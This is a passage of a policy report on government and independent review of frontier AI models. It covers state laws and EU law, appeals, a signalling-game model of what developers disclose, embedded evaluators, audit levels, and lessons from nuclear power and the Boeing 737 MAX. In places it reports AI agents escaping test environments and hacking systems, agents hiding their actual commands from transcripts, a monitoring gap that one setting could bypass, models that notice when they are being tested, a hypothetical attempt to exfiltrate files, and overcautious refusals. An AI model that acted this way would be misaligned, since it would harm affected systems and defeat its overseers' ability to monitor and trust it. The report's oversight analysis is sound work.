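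Chinese open-weight models limit what a review of American models can achieve. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of the eight that could reproduce the demonstration behind the controls on Fable 5. If a similar model is freely available, restricting the American one may inconvenience defenders without stopping many attackers. A board therefore has to consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models already available.

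In August, five US senators argued in Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that unpredictable restrictions encourage companies to switch to Chinese models. They pointed out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended Anthropic's models. This suggests that investors expected the laboratory to benefit, but it doesn't show that customers switched. The senators also wrote that after OpenAI's models hacked a company, the company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. This is better evidence that overcautious safeguards push companies toward Chinese models than that government review does, although the senators suspect that fear of the government makes the safeguards stricter.

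### What the states and the EU require

Three American states have passed binding laws that require less than a pre-release review. California passed the first, SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

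The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties under the three laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. The EU has much broader powers, which The Next Web describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

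| Law | In effect | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
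| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, with annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers |

California applies its full requirements to developers that have passed both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, so neither Wick nor Corbel would have to publish a framework. *Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape how well the law works. Covered companies may still be able to comply by publishing a weak framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticise the state laws for not guaranteeing that a framework meets any standard of adequacy.

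The Illinois audits could address part of this problem, because someone outside the company will look at its practices every year. Much will depend on who chooses the auditor. Under the advocacy group's blueprint, the government would do all the examinations at first. If enough good private auditors emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for every area of risk and the government would assign another, so a developer that hired a lenient auditor would still face one it had not picked.

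These laws may not survive in their current form. In December 2025, Trump signed an order empowering the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws the Attorney General considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). If the federal government won such a case before Congress passed its own law, developers might face fewer requirements than they do now.

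In the EU, the maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less, so a start-up with a turnover of €8 million could be fined nearly twice that amount. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to pay the maximum, but the limit protects it much less than it protects a large company.

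OpenAI and Anthropic may provide the first important test of these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU may be unable to review an unreleased model that has already caused harm in testing, even though it can review less capable models on sale. The American blueprint avoids this gap by counting a developer's internal use as deployment.

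### Who hears an appeal?

An authority with the right powers can require a review, attach conditions to a model's release, delay the release or exclude the model from the market. Any of these decisions could be wrong, and developers' chances of getting a mistake corrected vary a great deal.

| Decision | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: this model needs a review | No appeal under the June order | The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the EU courts |
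| Conditions: fix this before release | No appeal under the June order, so the developer negotiates | EU courts |
| Delay: wait before release | No appeal under the June order | No routine waiting period, but EU courts can review a restriction |
| Exclusion: nobody may use this model | An appeal within the Commerce Department if it used export controls, with limited access to courts | EU courts |

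The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue on the grounds that officials had broken the order's rules, though it might sue on other grounds, such as the First Amendment. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass accountability in the courts. Export controls are also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted them from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies' decisions.

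California's approach gives developers more protection. The state's attorney general has to bring a civil case to collect a fine under SB 53, so a judge hears the developer's side before it pays anything. This is easier to arrange for a fine than for a dangerous model, since a fine can wait. (A private self-regulatory organisation could also exclude a developer by refusing it membership, and it would need an appeals process of its own.)

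An appeal may be worth little when the delay is short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release, and few courts could have heard the case in that time. OpenAI would have gained more from a firm deadline after which it could release the model unless officials gave written reasons for a longer wait. Conditions are harder to appeal because a developer that accepts them during private talks has no formal decision to challenge, and the public may never learn what it agreed to change. In their letter, the senators asked the administration how it records such changes, what notice companies receive, and how companies can present evidence or appeal.

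Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set by law, transparent, and based on technical facts. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation shows how this could work in an emergency. An order to stop using a model would take effect at once but expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force while the court quickly considered the case, but would end if the court missed a fixed deadline. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or about to happen.

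Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court over Fable 5 by 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June. Instead, the controls lasted until 30 June without a public hearing. A judge would probably have asked why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the eight other models that could do the same thing, and the government might have had a good answer in its classified evidence. The judge would also have needed technical advisers with security clearances and no ties to Anthropic or its competitors. A quick ruling would matter even more to Wick, which could run out of money while it waited.

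## How can developer participation improve what a board knows?

A review board can only weigh the evidence it has, and some of the best evidence about a model exists only inside the company that built it. This includes the model's training history, because behaviour can appear partway through training and leave no visible trace in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned that it might be taking a test at a rate that rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. It also describes an error at Anthropic that let a model's private reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes, which could have made that reasoning less revealing. Tests of the finished models alone would not have revealed the increase or the error.

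Developers also know when their own tests have missed problems. Anthropic's automated tests missed severe problems in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. If Halyard had discovered a similar weakness in its tests, Petrel's clean results would be much weaker evidence, but a board that saw only those results wouldn't know that.

Developers can also tell a board how they use their models internally. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal activity, but its monitors for reading models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Average coverage can be high even if monitoring has a gap where the danger is greatest.

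Near misses are the easiest incidents to leave out of a report. Suppose Petrel tried to copy files to an outside server and a firewall stopped it. Halyard might omit the attempt because it caused no harm, even though the board could learn from it what Petrel might do behind a weaker firewall.

The obvious way to get all this information is to ask Halyard for it.

### Why asking is not enough

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a situation in which one party knows the facts and another makes the decision. The decision-maker cannot check what the informed party reports, and both know that their interests differ.

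In Petrel's case, the risk is a number between 0 and 1. Halyard knows the number, but the board considers every value equally likely. The board wants its caution to match the risk, so a risk of 0.6 calls for caution of 0.6. Halyard loses sales when the board is cautious, so it wants caution to be lower than the risk by an amount b. If b is 0.1 and the risk is 0.6, Halyard wants caution of 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the caution it wanted and the caution it got.

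If the board believes any number Halyard reports, Halyard will report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5. The board can anticipate this and add 0.1 to every report, but then Halyard will subtract 0.2. Halyard can undo any correction the board makes, so the board cannot trust an exact number.

The board can trust a vaguer report. When b is 0.1, Halyard can credibly tell the board whether the risk is "low", meaning below 0.7, or "high", meaning above it. The board responds with caution at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". If the risk is 0.6, Halyard wants caution of 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "low". If the risk is 0.8, it wants caution of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully reports "high". The boundary has to be at 0.7 because Halyard would then want caution of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses.

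With more than two levels, the same reasoning makes each level narrower than the one below it by 4b. If the top level has width w, the widths of N levels add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, Halyard's reports can separate N levels only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

The board's expected squared error is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 when N is the largest value that satisfies this condition. If Halyard made the decision itself, caution would always be too low by b, so the squared error would be b².

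| Gap in interests (b) | Levels that reports can separate | Board's error, using reports | Error if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.1225 |

With only one reporting level, every report is the same, so the board learns nothing and its error is 0.083, the same as with no report.

A board should also learn more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance. At a gap of 0.1, a report of "low" covers 70% of the possible risks, while "high" covers only 30%.

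The last column shows that letting the developer decide works better than a board with no information as long as b is below about 0.29. In the first two rows, it also works better than a board that relies on the developer's reports. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that a manager can do better by handing a decision to a biased expert than by asking the expert for advice, provided that the bias is small enough. A board that only listens to developers may therefore be worse than no board. American aviation regulators delegated in a similar way when they let Boeing's employees certify parts of its aircraft.

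That result assumes that too much caution is as bad as too little. If too little were ten times as bad, a board with no information would choose a caution level of about 0.76, and letting the developer decide would be better only if b were below about 0.14. For a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, a factor of ten may be too small.

### Four ways to get a better answer

The most direct remedy is to verify what the developer reports, and even a crude check can help a lot. If an evaluator could establish only whether Petrel's risk was above or below 0.5, the board's error would fall to 0.021, no matter how far the board's interests were from Halyard's. The error is 0.031 when the board relies on unverified reports from a developer whose interests differ from its own by 0.1.

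When a board can verify test results, it can also learn from a developer's silence. Suppose Halyard cannot fake a test result but can withhold it. Halyard would show the board an excellent result, so the board should assume that a missing result is worse than excellent. A developer with a fairly good result then has a reason to reveal it too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. This reasoning works only if the board knows that Halyard ran the test, so a board could ask developers to register their tests in advance.

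A board can also listen to people with opposing interests. A competitor would like the board to be strict with Petrel, so if it says Petrel is safe, that is stronger evidence than the same statement from Halyard. Competitors rarely know enough about each other's models to help much, but a Halyard engineer who thinks the launch is premature may know a great deal about Petrel.

Another option is to punish false reports. If Halyard would gain $20 million by hiding a bad result and had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding it unprofitable. With a fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, the expected penalty would be $100,000. A board that cannot impose large fines could improve the odds of catching a false report instead.

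Finally, the board can try to narrow the gap between its interests and Halyard's. In the model, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the error, from 0.031 to 0.016. If the board started its tests during training and promised a decision by a fixed date, Halyard would lose less time and money when it gave an honest warning.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Halyard will return with other AI models, so it has a reputation to protect. The board doesn't know b, risk is not a single number, and people within a company want different things. Most importantly, the developer may not know the risk either, so even an honest developer can give the board a wrong answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the group of leading developers, acknowledges that outside assessors may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary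 data or expertise.

Each remedy has a rough counterpart in practice:

| Remedy | Practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verify claims | Outside evaluators with deep access | The developer may control the access |
| Hear opposing interests | Protected channels for employees | One person may see only part of the problem |
| Penalise false reports | Required reporting | A report can be true but too vague to use |
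| Narrow the gap in interests | Staff secondments | The engineer may still be loyal to the developer |

### Reports, loans and employees

When reporting is mandatory, lawmakers decide what developers must report on. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers may support such rules, because disclosure puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors must disclose too. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

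A true report can still be as coarse as Halyard's "low". In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the report, calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so this doesn't show that it meant to mislead anyone. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.3. A reporting rule should therefore require developers to give their estimate, its range and the data behind it, as well as which side of a threshold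 they think they are on.

A secondment, like the one Anthropic promised the US government's testers, temporarily gives a board someone who can interpret such data. An engineer from Halyard could tell the board which of 50 logs to read first, or point out that a question is too vague to reveal a problem.

The secondment narrows the gap in interests only if it makes the engineer less dependent on Halyard. The board could therefore pay the engineer's salary itself and require Halyard to guarantee the engineer the same job afterwards. The board could also have the engineer help design questions for all developers but take no part in Petrel's case.

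Current employees may know about problems that their company's official reports leave out. The public learned about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India from a former OpenAI researcher, not from either company's reports. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell visiting evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. But staff may also move sensitive conversations where the evaluators cannot see them.

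Employees need a confidential way to contact the board directly, and protection from retaliation. The board should treat their reports as leads to check, because an employee can be mistaken or bear a grudge. Employees who own shares in the company may have a reason to keep quiet. If one of Halyard's engineers told the board about the blocked attempt to copy files, the board could request the firewall logs for that day, and Halyard could not easily claim that the logs did not exist.

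### Evaluators at a desk in the office

An embedded assessment combines several of these sources. Independent evaluators work temporarily inside the developer's offices or systems, where they can test equipment, interview staff and read internal documents. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, describe two early examples.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting. A bug also left some activity unmonitored when one agent started another. Anthropic fixed that bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR considered the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic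 could not have disclosed these flaws itself, because it did not know about them.

In July and August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six, partly because they needed to ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and request fuller records. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used techniques that could make the recorded commands differ from what they did. A board that had only asked for the transcripts might have assumed they were complete and accurate.

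The second investigation had serious limits, though. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before the next assessment:

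| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, alignment (whether models behave as intended) | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access on a par with the developer's own staff |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
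| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
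| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board of directors or a similar body, a government | The safety employee first, then the directors or a similar body if necessary |

The recommendation on access matters most for the problem of knowing what to ask. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If they requested something else, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Under the EU panel's rules, by contrast, the rapporteur has to show why a request is necessary. An evaluator with an employee's access could have come across Petrel's 60 refusals while reading ordinary test logs.

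One argument for a continuous evaluator presence is that internal systems change quickly, so findings soon go out of date. If developers can choose when to invite evaluators, they may also do it when they expect good news. Evaluators who are always there can also check whether a repair worked. However, they may become too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

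Each quarterly report would describe the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish its own plan, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. A review board could compare the reports over time to see whether the developer had fixed the problems it promised to fix.

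### What it costs to let evaluators in

The main drawback for a developer is the risk to its intellectual property. Evaluators working in its office may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how engineers improve a model without copying any files. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, activity logs, limits on taking notes off site, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

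On-site access can improve security. A remote evaluator needs passwords or digital keys that thieves could steal, whereas an evaluator in the office can use a supervised machine that never leaves the building. But if Halyard's precautions included escorting the evaluators everywhere and controlling their notes, employees might not speak freely and the evaluators might not follow up an unexpected finding.

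Assessments also carry legal risks for developers. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An evaluator's notes could similarly become evidence against a developer. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. The obvious solution is to require assessments of every frontier developer, although Charnock and colleagues mostly focus on what companies can start doing now.

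One possible compromise is an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not hide that the review took place. This might persuade nervous companies to take part. It would also let them withhold the worst results, but readers could draw their own conclusions from the missing findings, as with Halyard's missing test. A board should insist on seeing the findings even if the public cannot.

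An expert evaluator who spends three months at one company is not available during that time to test another company's model before its release.

### What METR could tell the public

The most thorough assessment so far shows how much difference redactions can make. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

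METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", is plausible. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could also disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than Charnock and colleagues recommend.

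In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement with its host is some evidence of METR's independence, and it also shows why the private data mattered.

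The public must now rely on METR's conclusion, which it cannot check. The communication model implies that how much people can learn from that conclusion depends on METR's interests rather than Anthropic's. A review board with a right to the full version would not have this problem. Evaluators have already seen such confidential material. In February, METR (2026) reviewed a version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk that included five passages missing from the public one.

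In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. Aswad (2026), in the Just Security article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

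Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

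The objection about authority is right, but it matters less if the evaluator's job is to inform a board that has its own authority. The ties are a bigger problem because they affect the information the board receives. One response is to use several evaluators with different backgrounds. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for this and for evaluators to be able to reveal where they disagree with one another and with company staff. Its conditions would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with a frontier developer or accepting payment that depends on their findings.

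Payment of any kind from developers to evaluators remains a problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

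OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Even perfect access would not solve two problems that Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator can check whether Halyard's filter blocked 300 attacks, but cannot verify a claim as vague as "Petrel is safe". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise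 and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can show a board how much a finding relies on the developer's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

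Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they considered the best existing practice at the time, as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers is level 2, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, so a board still has to allow for the possibility of a determined developer deceiving its auditors.

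The levels would help Petrel's board compare audits. Suppose one auditor reads Halyard's test results and another repeats the tests, interviews the engineers and inspects the servers. Both might conclude that the filter works, but the board should put much more weight on the second conclusion. Without a common scale, the two reports could look equally reassuring.

The proposal also goes beyond the internal use of AI, which is the focus of Charnock and colleagues. Its audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would choose their own measures rather than just confirm the company's, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Some information might be too sensitive for even an auditor to read directly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse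 or summarise it. That would protect trade secrets, but the auditor would need to verify the AI system's work, particularly if the developer had built it.

An auditor also needs access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). That same month, it committed to hosting embedded evaluators. A developer that can choose its examiners can give one extensive access and refuse another, so a board's mandate should guarantee access for the evaluators the board chooses.

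## What happened when other industries took part in their own review?

Companies in other industries helped judge the safety of their own products before AI developers did. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Boeing's employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the government, and experts with ties to drug companies have voted on those companies' drugs. The results differed widely, and the reasons they differed suggest when a review board can rely on the industry it oversees.

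### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that sets standards stricter than the law requires and inspects its members against them. INPO describes how it works in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026). It has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from the member companies, and a council of 10 to 15 outsiders advises the board.

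INPO evaluates a plant by sending a team that includes employees of other operators. These employees run similar equipment, so they can recognise a sloppy repair or a weak excuse. Operators also lend employees to INPO, who later bring ideas back to their own plants. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

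INPO has no legal power to close a plant, so it relies mainly on embarrassment and financial pressure. At a yearly conference, chief executives attend a closed session where they see performers ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives near the bottom have to face their peers in the room. A bad evaluation can also raise a company's insurance rates.

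Companies put up with this because their leaders believed that a disaster at any plant would hurt every operator. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an in-depth account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island, is named for this belief. Liability law strengthened it by requiring all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, argues that this made them one another's insurers. It also helped that most utilities at the time had a regional monopoly, so a company could help a badly run plant without losing customers to it.

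Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much success. In 1987, the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter probably had more force because the plant was already closed.

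### How much credit does the institute deserve?

Nuclear plants run much better than they did in 1979. INPO reports that the median plant now has a capability factor above 93%, meaning it is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest levels ever. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO acknowledges that the industry is struggling to cut the number of serious events to half the 2021 level.

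It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also changing at the time. After the accident, it set up a task force to propose changes to basic safety policy, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's own trade association, NEI, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and its use of risk analysis.

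Camacho mentions a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is some of the better evidence for INPO, but any such model depends on an assumption about what operators would have done without INPO.

The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years add up to 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, going that long without a serious accident is compatible with a rate of up to one in 1,500 reactor-years, or one accident every 15 years across the country.

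INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. It argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust that the information will stay private, which is probably true. In 1992, after a consumer group asked to see safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out how INPO rates it, and independent researchers cannot check whether badly rated plants go on to have more accidents.

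INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, which is developing small reactors, said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know what the NRC would require. INPO has set up a committee to hear what new companies need and consider changing its methods, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). These companies haven't seen the benefits that older operators have, but an accident at any of their reactors could hurt the whole industry, whether or not they join INPO.

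At the same time, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is risky if inspections helped create that culture. The NRC has also had trouble before checking that operators kept their promises. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators had reported as finished but the NRC had not verified.

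### What the aviation regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, went further than the NRC by letting a company's own employees act on the agency's behalf. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to confirm that the design meets its rules. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, managed and paid these employees. Under an earlier system, the FAA had appointed such employees itself and dealt with them directly.

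Delegation can be sensible, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. But as with Halyard and its board, it works well only if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model. It had also agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, so it could lose a lot of money if the FAA decided that the MAX was very different from earlier 737s.

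One important difference between the 737 MAX and earlier 737s was software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines in a new position, so Boeing added MCAS to make it handle like its predecessors, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA staff who worked on the safety review did not learn of the change.

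On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS on both flights. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. They published their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), they concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. They found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They also thought the FAA had assigned too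 few specialists to the project, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), they thought Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators.

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as an addition to an existing system, and the FAA based its decision about how closely to examine MCAS partly on that description. The FAA therefore left more of the work to Boeing and had fewer chances to discover that the description was misleading.

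The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on its own investigation and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee found that Boeing had tested how quickly a pilot would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. One test pilot took more than 10 seconds, which Boeing considered potentially catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reported undue pressure.

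More specialists at the FAA might not have been enough, because FAA managers had undercut their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on safety questions, the House investigators said, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The investigators called this regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the reform bill that followed had support from both parties.

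Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that act without a command from the pilot. The FAA has to approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. Before delegating work on a critical system, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law prohibits managers from interfering with the employees who do the delegated work.

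The same law required an expert panel to review the safety culture of companies with delegated powers. In February 2024, three years after the law passed, the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations about Boeing. Boeing had reorganised the unit that worked for the FAA, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but they could still use pay and furlough decisions to retaliate against an engineer who delayed a certification. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

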